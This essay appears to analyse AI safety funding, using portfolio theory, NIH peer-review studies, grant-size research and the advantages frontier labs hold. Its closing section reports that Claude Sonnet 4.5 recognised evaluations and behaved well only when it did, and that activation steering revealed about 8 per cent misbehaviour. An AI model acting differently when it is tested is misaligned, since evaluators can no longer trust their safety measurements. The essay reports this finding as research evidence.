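The alpha in the formula should already allow for the analyst's mistakes. If the average alpha is zero, the adjustment multiplies the analyst's forecast by the square of the correlation between their forecasts and true alphas. A forecast of 5 per cent becomes 1.8 per cent if the correlation is 0.6, but only 0.2 per cent if it is 0.2. The better analyst should therefore take a position about nine times as large on the same forecast.

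Weak insight can still be valuable in finance because an investor can apply a small advantage to many shares repeatedly, and the gains add up. Kane (2010), in *Forecast Precision and Portfolio Performance*, found that an analyst is worth having if their forecasts have a correlation of only 0.032 with the abnormal returns that follow. A foundation that picks one proposal out of ten with that accuracy would expect to gain only 0.05 standard deviations over a random pick, which might not cover the cost of the review.

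Gains from many positions add up fully only if the risks are independent. Kane and Marcus show by formula that analysing ten shares whose residual returns have a correlation of 0.5 is worth no more than analysing 1.8 independent ones. Residual returns can move together because the shares belong to the same industry, so an analyst who covers a single industry saves research time but loses some of the benefit of diversifying. Funders who specialise face a similar trade-off whenever a problem needs only one success.

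A funder can't bet against a project it thinks is bad, whereas shares can be sold short. Kane and Marcus estimate that investors who can't sell short have to analyse twice as many shares to get the same value, because they can't profit from the half that look overpriced. A foundation that discovers a popular research programme is hopeless can only decline to fund it or try to persuade others not to.

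How much a funder of expected good should put into the area it knows best depends on how crowded that area becomes. Suppose theory and empirical work each have $100 million, returns are logarithmic and an average proposal in either area is worth 1. The foundation's best theory grant is then worth 1.92 and its best empirical grant 1.31. If its picks stay that good as it spends more, it should put its first $47 million into theory. Crowding then cancels the advantage of theory, so the foundation should divide further money between the areas. A foundation with $10 million should put all of it into theory. One with $1 billion and the same skills should put about $614 million into theory and $386 million into empirical work.

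### Where grants differ from investments

An index fund is a sensible choice for investors who know nothing about individual companies, because share prices already reflect other people's research. Research areas have no such price, and funders seldom publish their full reasons, so the theory foundation can't easily tell whether its enthusiasm is unusual. A foundation that simply copies the average funder will add money to areas that other funders already support, and may be adding to a cascade.

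Investors mostly keep what they earn, while everyone can benefit from research. Someone who spots an underpriced share gains partly at the expense of the less informed person who sells it, so they have reason to keep quiet. A foundation that wants to make AI safer loses nothing when others act on its discovery, unless it also wants the credit, as the researchers do in Dasgupta and Maskin's model. It should therefore usually publish its reasons.

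Publishing also changes what the foundation should learn. An investor's research is most useful where that investor has the most money, but a foundation's published research is useful in proportion to all the money it influences, if other funders listen. A foundation that gives $2 million a year to theory might do more good by finding a flaw in the evidence behind $100 million of empirical grants than by learning more about theory. Some specialists therefore have a reason to work in consensus areas, even if their employers never make a grant there.

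Results also take longer in research. The investor in the basic model buys once, collects the payoff in the next period, and knows from the start how precise each signal will be. A funder has to estimate how good its own judgement is, and may wait ten years to find out whether a theory was useful. By then the staff who chose it may have left. Valchev's investors are in a more similar position because they need to sell before the final payoff. They profit from finding an underpriced asset only if other investors later agree with them, so they have some reason to learn what others are learning, especially when the average investor is well informed. A small foundation may likewise need a larger funder to continue its projects and an AI lab to use the results, so it may do very little good by spotting something that nobody else will ever recognise.

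In Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's model, each investor is too small to affect the others, but one grant can change what another funder does. Suppose the foundation makes a theory grant worth 1.92, and a less expert funder responds by withdrawing one worth 1.31. If that money leaves AI safety, the total value of grants rises by only about 0.6. If the other funder instead uses it for a grant worth 1.92 in an area it judges as well as the foundation judges theory, the total rises by about 2.5. The foundation should therefore ask other funders about their plans before it enters an area, and could offer to split the cost with any that would otherwise leave.

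## Do evaluators who know a subject choose better research?

The theory foundation's advantage depended on the assumptions that its ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with true value in theory and only 0.2 in empirical work. Real funders rarely know how closely their ratings track true value. The closest evidence comes from medicine, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records of the applications it rejects as well as those it funds.

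### Reviewers who work close to the applicant

The NIH funds grant applications almost entirely in order of the scores they receive from committees of working scientists. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that reviewers judge work in their own area more accurately but also favour it.

The two effects leave different patterns. A biased reviewer helps every application in the area, whatever its quality, while a well-informed one helps the good applications and hurts the bad. Li therefore estimated an equation of this form:

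chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness

Here c measures bias, because it changes the chance of funding by the same amount at every level of quality. The term d measures expertise, because it makes funding depend more on quality when a reviewer works close to the applicant.

The equation needs a measure of quality that also covers rejected applications. Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, explains that applicants for the NIH's main grant, the R01, have often nearly finished some of the research when they apply, and they publish it whether or not they win. Li matched the titles of 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 with papers that the applicants published within a year of the review, usually too soon for the grant to have paid for the work. Li then measured quality by the number of citations those papers had received by 2008. Funded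 and rejected applications with the same score did about equally well, which suggests that winning a grant didn't distort the measure.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations from everyone, so Li compared applicants considered at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members assess more applications than temporary members and have more influence.

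Each extra permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21 per cent. Li attributes 0.5 points of that increase to bias. Every 100 extra citations went with a 0.67-point higher chance of funding when no permanent member was close to the applicant, and a 1.09-point higher chance when one was, which made committees about 63 per cent more responsive to quality.

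Li estimates that the funded research would have received 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations if committees had treated applicants whose work was close to the reviewers' own like everyone else. Barring reviewers with a stake in the outcome would therefore reduce bias but probably make the overall choice slightly worse. In the 2017 version, Li says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

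The main weakness is the use of citations to measure quality. At least three quarters of the applications in the published version had no matched citations, so the results depend on a minority. If a whole field shares its reviewers' prejudices, citations will make those prejudices look like good judgement. The estimate also leaves out people whom bias discourages. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worried that students from minorities or rural institutions might not enter a field that looks like a club.

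Li's results also don't show that personal connections are harmless. The NIH already excludes an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues, so the reviewers in the study were closer to the applicants' work than to the applicants themselves. At China's main science funder, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that researchers with connections to a panel member were more likely to win grants than those without, but their publications were of lower quality. The obvious explanation is that panel members favoured researchers they were connected to.

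A funder could let specialists rank the proposals in their area and have other people set the area's budget, which might keep the specialists' expertise without their bias. Li did not test this arrangement. It would matter for the theory foundation, whose mathematicians may choose well among theory proposals but still overrate theory as a whole.

### Whether review scores predict results

Li and another economist, Leila Agha, also studied the results of 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Grants with scores 10 percentile points (one standard deviation) worse produced about 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer papers and 22 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 0.1 per cent. The reviewers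 apparently noticed something the applicants' CVs didn't show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much bleaker conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 per cent, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the scores would rank them correctly only 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score, 17 per cent produced no citations. Only grants with scores in about the top 2 per cent stood out from the rest.

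These findings are compatible. Grants in the full data received an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a 15 per cent difference in the average is hard to see in any single case. Such weak information can help an agency that makes thousands of awards a good deal, but it can give very little help to a foundation choosing between two strong proposals.

Explaining 1 per cent of the variation means a correlation of 0.1, but this probably understates the reviewers' ability. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that funded grants cover a narrow range of scores, and that the few funded despite worse scores are not a random sample. The NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers have found, so the original score is a poorer guide to the final project. Lindner and Nakamura worked at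 the NIH centre that runs the reviews, but their objections are standard statistical ones.

If citations fell with worsening scores as steeply among all applications as they did in the best fifth, the correlation between scores and citations would be about 0.4. This estimate is probably too high, because Li and Agha found the steepest relationship among the very best scores. Reviewers' accuracy may therefore be between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on whether a funder has already removed the weak proposals.

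### Experts as harsh markers

Li had to infer the effect of closeness from committee records, but Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. An American medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The experimenters recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had never published on the disease, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each. The evaluators worked alone, did not know who had written the proposals, and scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, which gave 2,130 scores in total.

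Keywords from each evaluator's papers showed how close their expertise was to each proposal. After adjustment for how generous each evaluator was and how well each proposal did overall, the closest evaluators gave scores about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones, roughly half the standard deviation of 1.7 points. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, closeness very probably caused the difference.

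This seems to contradict Li, whose reviewers favoured work close to their own. But NIH reviewers know the applicants' names and discuss the applications together, so they can act as advocates, which the medical school's evaluators could not. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that career interests explained the harsh scores, since the harshness didn't vary with seniority or increase sharply for especially close work. They think experts score work lower because they notice more of its flaws.

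The experiment can't show whether the experts were right, because nobody observed the proposals' true quality. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluators' scores, instead of everyone's average, moved them by about 32 places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average, so these two rankings agreed to some extent. Distant evaluators' scores were no more scattered than the experts', although they would have been if ignorance merely added random error. But similar scores aren't necessarily accurate, since people who understand little of a proposal may all give it a safe score.

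If a funder sent theory proposals to mathematicians and empirical ones to generalists, the theory proposals would tend to get lower scores even if they were just as good, so the funder could easily misread the results. The funder could reduce this problem by asking each reviewer to score some proposals from both areas, then adjusting for how harshly that reviewer marks each kind.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points below the least novel. They measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The effect came mainly from the most novel fifth, and a little novelty helped. Experts and outsiders did not clearly differ in how they treated novelty, so knowing a subject may not make an evaluator more open to unusual work in it.

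The evidence on novelty is much weaker than the evidence on closeness. It comes from only 689 scores, and the experimenters could not assign novelty at random. Without adjustments for the topic, the author's record and the way the proposal was written, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points and is not statistically significant. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals deserve lower scores on average.

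### Letting one person overrule the reviewers

Some funders give a knowledgeable member of staff the final choice. The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, gives its programme directors wide autonomy. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency does not strictly follow its outside reviewers' ranking. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with a portfolio based on traditional peer review.

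The directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about. According to an earlier version of the paper, this was especially true if at least one reviewer thought highly of the proposal. The directors also seemed to prefer proposals that reviewers had called "creative". Goldstein and Kearney found no significant reduction in short-term project performance.

Suppose three reviewers score one proposal 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 8 and 2. An ordinary ranking would put the first ahead because its average is higher. A director who knows the technology can ask whether the reviewer who gave a 2 had found a fatal flaw or just disliked the approach. If the agency needs a few great successes more than many moderate ones, the second proposal may be the better bet. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging scores holds back novel ideas because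 reviewers are less likely to all rate them highly.

The ARPA-E study is better evidence that giving directors discretion does little harm than that directors have special insight. If review scores predict as little among good proposals as Fang and colleagues found, even a director who overruled them at random would do little damage. Short-term performance is also a poor guide to whether a project will transform an industry. Kearney invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, though this doesn't obviously favour either answer.

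The NIH data include a little evidence that staff can do better than chance. About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's study had scores worse than the 50th percentile, so NIH staff must have made an exception for them. These grants received more citations than their scores would have predicted. But staff probably reserved such exceptions for unusually strong cases, and might do worse if they overruled reviewers more often.

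### The cost of leaving a familiar area

Specialising also matters for the researchers who do the work. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their earlier subjects in millions of papers and patents. The further people moved, the less impact their new work had. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. They also found it when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic prompted the move, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because people change subjects when their work is already going badly.

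Researchers seem to expect that changing subjects will set them back. Kyle Myers studied NIH grants for particular topics and found that it took a substantial amount of funding to move scientists even slightly from their usual subjects. Myers also found that these grants attracted more productive scientists, whose work might be worth more than the extra expense. A funder that wants to fill a neglected area should therefore budget for a slow start, but need not expect only weak applicants.

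The pivot penalty concerns doing research, so it is better evidence of execution advantages than of epistemic ones. But evaluators may also do worse outside their own field. Boudreau and colleagues cite psychological research in which experts working outside their usual domain did worse than simple statistical formulas. An institution with a good record in one area should be cautious about assuming that its judgement will carry over to another.

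### Could AI supply the expertise?

AI tools might make specialist judgement affordable for any funder. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, their system chose correctly 64 per cent of the time and human experts 49 per cent. They had trained the system's model on about 6,000 past comparisons and given it a tool for finding relevant papers. General-purpose models at the time did no better than chance, but models have improved a great deal since.

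AI may reduce a funder's advantage in judging experiments well before its advantage in judging theory. Empirical AI research produces thousands of results that a model can learn from, while few theoretical approaches to AI safety have clearly succeeded or failed so far. The test only covered predicting which method would score higher on a set of benchmarks, but a funder also needs to know whether a higher score would make anyone safer.

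### How large an advantage is plausible?

As a rough guide, if knowing an area makes an evaluator 63 per cent more responsive to quality, as Li estimates, an institution whose ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with true value in an unfamiliar area might reach 0.33 in a familiar one. That is well below the 0.6 in the foundation's example. The table repeats the choice of one proposal from ten, with the average proposal worth 1. The break-even columns show how much more crowded the familiar area can be while remaining the better choice.

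| Accuracy in unfamiliar area | Accuracy in familiar area | Extra value of best pick | Break-even, logarithmic | Break-even, gentler curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.2 (original example) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |

An advantage of this size could settle the choice between two areas with similar funding, but it would rarely justify joining an area with several times as much funding as the alternative. It would still give the theory foundation a modest extra reason to stay in its less crowded area.

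The gap between specialists and generalists may be larger than Li's comparison suggests, because it was between scientists on the same committee, who all knew something about the subject. When Li compared applications by the same person at different meetings, quality hardly affected the decision unless the applicant had a close reviewer. Committees also differed greatly in how much they favoured better applications. At the median committee, an application one standard deviation better was about 6 per cent more likely to win funding, compared with 13 per cent at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter or so, better applications were less likely to win. Closeness to applicants explained only a small part of these differences, so some institutions may judge research much better than others for reasons other than knowledge of the subject.

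These medical figures are hard to apply to AI safety. An R01 reviewer can often judge the applicant's existing results, while a safety funder may have only a plan and an opinion of the person. This lack of evidence makes everyone's ratings less accurate, but it could make specialist knowledge either more valuable or nearly useless. Citations are also a worse measure in AI safety, because a small community that shares friends and assumptions can heavily cite work that doesn't make any AI system safer. Energy research has a firmer test, since a battery eventually has to work at a price people will pay.

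Another difference is that NIH rules would have kept Evan Hubinger out of the decision to fund Jesse Hoogland's team, because he was Hoogland's mentor. Li's evidence in favour of interested reviewers covers only the milder closeness that the NIH allows, and the evidence from China is a reason to be more careful about friends, colleagues and former students.

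## Does a variety of funders and grants produce better science?

Even skilled reviewers miss good proposals, so a field might do better with several kinds of funding than with the best single kind. "Diversity of funding" can mean having many funders, many small grants, different rules for choosing and supporting researchers, or grants in many subjects. A field can have any of these without the others. For example, one foundation could award 200 small grants by lottery across twenty subjects, and ten foundations could all fund the same large laboratory for the same reasons. Researchers have studied grant size and selection rules in some depth, but they have hardly tested the effect of having more funders.

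### Longer and freer funding

Most American academic life scientists depend on the NIH, whose standard grants fund a defined project and come up for renewal after three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, chooses people instead of projects, typically appoints them for five years, and lets them change direction. It renews most of them at least once, and those it drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether these terms lead to bolder research. Manso had argued in earlier theoretical work that people explore more when early failure is penalised little and long-term success is well rewarded. Hughes's terms roughly fit that description. It ended 15.5 per cent of appointments at the first review and 28 per cent at the second, and only the second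 decision clearly depended on what the scientist had published.

Hughes picks scientists who are already successful, so a simple comparison would credit the programme with their talent. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 scientists appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes in the same fields. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Hughes appointment, p, from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, type of laboratory and similar facts. They then gave each prize winner a weight:

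weight = p / (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50 per cent chance of appointment has a weight of 1, and one with a 10 per cent chance has a weight of one ninth. The paper drops 49 scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, then compares how much each group's output changed.

| Papers by Hughes investigators | Difference from similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
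| Among the most cited 5% | 55% more |
| Among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Cited less than any of the scientist's earlier papers | 35% more |

The last row, which compares the groups only after the appointments, is the best sign that Hughes investigators took more risks. If Hughes had only picked better scientists, they should have had fewer failures. When failures are counted as papers in the least cited quarter of the literature, the estimated rise is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The gain at the top is also uncertain, since its standard error implies a range from about 23 to 215 per cent. Hughes investigators pulled ahead only four or five years after appointment, so a funder that expects AI to change drastically within three years might not be able to wait for such gains.

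Hughes investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees. The study therefore tests the combined effect of freedom, patience, expert feedback and generous budgets on an elite group. It offers one hint that a second funder can help. When Hughes investigators applied to the NIH, its panels gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the panels disliked exploratory work, but admit that Hughes investigators may have put less effort into their applications because they already had funding.

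Scientists who are free to redirect a grant can sometimes pursue a project that would otherwise need a second funder. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the third, on targeting genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. His case doesn't show how often such freedom leads to good science, because nobody keeps track of the scientists who ignored similar advice and failed.

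### A few large grants or many small ones

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on whether to concentrate money on a few researchers or spread it among many. Nineteen studies compared grant size with researchers' performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought no gain, a loss, or diminishing returns above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants went with better performance, but did not check for such a threshold.

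This count is weaker evidence than it sounds. A larger grant can still be worth having when returns diminish, and 10 of the 24 studies that related funding to performance used only simple correlations. Most of the literature concerns North America or biomedicine. The thresholds also vary widely. At one NIH institute, a laboratory's output fell once its funding passed about $750,000, while at another, returns diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million.

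One of the 17 studies shows what the argument rests on. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology who held grants from the same national council. They fitted this relationship:

impact = a × fundingᵇ

If b is 1, total output doesn't depend on how a council divides its money among equally good researchers, but if b is below 1, smaller grants produce more in total. For the number of papers, b was 0.40 in animal biology, 0.84 in chemistry and 0.39 in ecology. Doubling an animal biologist's grant would be associated with 32 per cent more papers, whereas funding a second, similar biologist would double the output. A chemist with twice the money would publish 79 per cent more, though the data could not rule out a doubling.

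Concentrating money on fewer researchers did no better at producing outstanding papers. Fortin and Currie estimated that the best paper by a researcher with twice the average grant would have 58 per cent more citations than the best paper by an average grantee. But if the council split the money between two researchers, the better of their two best papers would usually be cited more than the richer researcher's, which would have 14 per cent fewer citations. Two small grants also produced 20 per cent more highly cited papers than one large grant. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences in impact between researchers, so funding a second researcher gives the council another chance of finding an exceptional one.

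All of these researchers had won grants, so the results are weaker evidence about the applicants whom the council rejected. A council may also give larger grants to expensive work, which would make large grants look unproductive. Fortin and Currie partly address this by following the same people over time, and found that those whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more.

Whether returns to research funding appear to increase or diminish can depend on a few unusual researchers. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) studied 12,720 researchers in Québec. In natural sciences and engineering, doubling a researcher's funding was associated with 18 per cent more top-cited papers in the full data. Removing about 2 per cent of the researchers as outliers raised the figure to 133 per cent, which means increasing returns.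 Many of the best-funded people were deans or heads of department, who may lend their names to applications and do little of the research. For the other eight combinations of field and measure, returns diminished with or without the outliers.

### When small grants become too thin

The strongest argument for concentrating money is that some costs don't shrink with the grant. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites telescopes, particle accelerators and large databases, and adds that small groups may have too few people for their interactions to produce new ideas. Administration is another fixed cost. If four people apply for each award, and each application uses $10,000 of applicants' and reviewers' time, the process costs $40,000 per award, which is 4 per cent of a $1 million grant but 40 per cent of a $100,000 one.

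Fixed costs can be combined with Fortin and Currie's formula. If each grant loses a fixed amount before any research begins, and the rest produces fundingᵇ, a funder with equally good applicants gets the most from its budget at this size:

best grant size = fixed cost / (1 − b)

| Fixed cost per grant | b = 0.40 | b = 0.65 | b = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $67,000 | $114,000 | $250,000 |
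| $1 million | $1.7m | $2.9m | $6.3m |

A theorist who needs only a salary may fit the top row, while a team that must spend $1 million on computing before it learns anything fits the bottom row. A dozen small grants to such teams would achieve nothing, even though returns diminish steeply beyond that first $1 million. If b is 1 or more, the formula sets no upper limit, and the funder should concentrate its money as much as it can.

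Having many funders can increase administration without adding any projects. Suppose five foundations each give $50,000 to the same team, and each grant requires $10,000 worth of staff time for forms and checks. Administration then costs the equivalent of 20 per cent of the funding, compared with 4 per cent if one foundation pays for everything. However, the team is more likely to survive the loss of a donor, and five sets of checks may catch more mistakes.

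### How panels treat unusual proposals

Several funders seem to mark down unusual work, as the evaluators at Boudreau's medical school did. Veugelers and colleagues found that the European Research Council penalised high-risk research, and in a Swiss study, scientists with a record of novel work got lower ratings and fewer grants (both cited in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, 2025). In Australia, interdisciplinary proposals had less success, according to research cited in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026). Nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved, so the low scores may have been fair.

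If the panels are too cautious, extra funders will help only if they choose differently. If ten funders each have a 10 per cent chance of accepting an unusual proposal and decide independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will accept it. The chance stays at 10 per cent if they all apply the same criteria in the same way. Funders that know different areas best should be closer to independent, since each would notice merits that the others missed.

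Funders differ in what they support. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measures how poorly a language model predicts the text of scientific papers. Papers with less predictable text were more likely to have support from US defence agencies such as DARPA. The relationship was weaker for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the main European agencies, and nearly flat for the largest Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. These differences could reflect how the agencies choose proposals or who applies to them.

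The design of a programme can also change what scientists study. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared American grantees with similar scientists who had not won the grants. After the award, the grantees' papers moved closer to the topic of the grant. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, which deliberately recruits newcomers to clean energy, and smaller for the NSF's general calls. A safety funder that wants new people in a neglected area may therefore need to recruit them rather than rely on an open call.

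### Lotteries and single-reviewer awards

Some funders have replaced part of the panel's judgement with chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand draws lots among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. In 2020, Mengyao Liu and colleagues reported a survey of its applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for these grants and 40 per cent accepted one for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may not save the time its advocates hope it will.

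Applicants' acceptance of a lottery doesn't show that it leads to better science. A lottery's winners and losers are alike on average, so comparing their later work would show what the money achieved, but not whether a panel would have chosen better. To test that, a funder would have to randomly assign some proposals to a lottery and the rest to a panel, then compare the later work of both sets of winners.

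Funders can also let one enthusiastic reviewer secure an award, as Denmark's Villum Foundation has done. Suppose five reviewers judge a daring proposal and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of loving it. A majority will back it 6 per cent of the time, but at least one reviewer will do so 67 per cent of the time. The rule also helps bad proposals. If each reviewer had a 5 per cent chance of loving a bad proposal, it would almost never win a majority, but at least one reviewer would back it 23 per cent of the time. Reviewers who can champion only one proposal have a reason to be selective.

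There seems to be little evidence on the research that such awards produce. The nearest comparison is ARPA-E, where programme directors overruled reviewers without any significant loss in short-term performance. This suggests that a funder can try letting individuals choose projects with little loss, but not that individuals choose better than panels.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

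A subject can stay narrow even when newcomers could get money to work on it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, half of them at 61 or younger. They used a text-matching algorithm to define small subfields of papers on the same topics as each scientist's recent work, then compared these with similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

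After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The increase was largest among highly cited papers. People who had never collaborated with the dead scientist published 38 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent, but no more of the least cited papers. Most of these researchers were new to the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on different literature.

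The dead scientists had rarely controlled the field's resources. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a famous rival. The increase in outsiders' papers was 18 per cent where the scientist had received more NIH money than the group's median, and about 1 per cent, indistinguishable from zero, where the scientist had received less. That fits the idea that concentrated funding deters newcomers, but well-funded scientists were also more eminent in other ways. Surviving collaborators in influential positions also seemed able to keep outsiders away.

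This study measures the effect of dominant individuals, since the NIH was the main funder before and after each death. The number of NIH grants supporting the outsiders' papers rose by about 12 per cent after the deaths. The same agency funded new approaches once people were willing to propose them, so a second agency might have changed little while the famous scientist was alive. The gain to science as a whole is smaller than the gain to the subfield, because the newcomers left other work to join it.

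### Nobody seems to have tested the number of funders

A direct test would compare similar fields after a funder entered or left one of them for reasons unrelated to the field's promise, while total spending stayed the same. No such study seems to exist. The best evidence on diverse funding comes from studies that vary something other than the number of funders.

| Study | What it tests | Why it leaves the number of funders open |
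|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues, on Hughes investigators | Selection rules and terms | Hughes also gave more money |
| Fortin and Currie | Size of grants | Every researcher had a grant from the same council |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Size of grants | Money from all funders is added together |
| Popp and colleagues | Selection rules and subjects | It compares programmes, not fields with more or fewer funders |
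| Azoulay and colleagues, on scientists' deaths | Subjects and approaches | The NIH was the main funder throughout |

A few studies come closer to testing whether a variety of funders helps. In one, Fortin and Currie found that researchers with grants from two national councils had no more impact than those with a grant from only one. This is a reason not to give the same person grants from both councils, but a second council could still help the field by funding people the first rejects.

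Studies of published papers have found mixed results. Aagaard and colleagues cite one in which papers did better if they acknowledged a greater variety of funders, but worse if they had more funders per author. In another study, the number of funders hardly predicted citations. *Funding, authorship patterns and citation impact of articles funded by Ukrainian agencies* (2025) draws on earlier research to suggest that having several sets of reviewers might improve a project. But promising projects may also attract more funders.

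The type of funder can affect what research produces. *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020) used sudden changes in narrow federal programmes to compare federal with industry funding at 22 American universities. A larger federal share led to fewer patents but more high-tech start-ups. This is good evidence that government and company funding produce different results, but it doesn't show what a third foundation adds to two similar ones.

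Having many funders doesn't guarantee variety in what gets funded. Madsen and Aagaard, in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics*, examined nearly 20,000 grants from 15 major public and private funders and found that the money went disproportionately to a small elite and a limited set of topics. The earlier review by Aagaard and colleagues explains how this can happen without anyone intending it. If funders use similar standards of excellence and don't keep track of one another's decisions, each will independently choose the same people.

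Recent events in the United States may eventually provide a better test. *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2023) reports that philanthropies gave $21.5 billion for research at American universities and nonprofits in 2021. As federal support became uncertain in 2025, the Simons Foundation received far more applications in mathematics and physical science, and other foundations had to reconsider where to invest (*Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*, Physics Today). Economists could compare the fields that foundations rescued with those they did not. But total funding changed along with the mix of funders, and foundations probably rescued the fields they thought most promising. The resulting papers will also need years to gather citations.

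For now, the case for more AI safety funders rests on reasoning about independent judgement and on the practical value of keeping research funded if a donor leaves. A new funder that hired from the same circles as Coefficient Giving and used the same criteria would still provide some protection against losing a donor. To widen the range of research, it would probably have to fund proposals that Coefficient rejects, and have good reasons for doing so.

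## What do frontier AI labs know that others do not?

Unlike other funders, labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also build the systems that safety researchers study. They see how a model behaves before anyone else can use it, and they can run experiments that few others could afford. This gives them a strong claim to an advantage, but only part of that advantage is in judging which research is worth doing.

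### What labs can see or do first

| What a lab has | Kind of advantage | Research it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Mostly epistemic, since they show which dangers are coming | Evaluations and audits before release |
| Training records and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) | Both, since they show when a behaviour began and allow experiments on its cause | How training shapes a model's goals |
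| Internal use by the lab's own staff | Epistemic, through early evidence of failures | Monitoring and the investigation of incidents |
| Activations (the numbers inside a model as it works) | Mostly execution | Interpretability |
| Large amounts of computing power, or compute | Execution | Large training experiments and automated research |

Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved both kinds of advantage. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. Researchers found that it had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. They measured the difference between its activations on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model misbehaved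 about 8 per cent of the time with this partial correction.

A funder who saw only the 0 per cent figure might have concluded that alignment needed less money, so knowing the figure was wrong was an epistemic advantage. Correcting it required access to the model's activations, which is an execution advantage, but the method was very simple.

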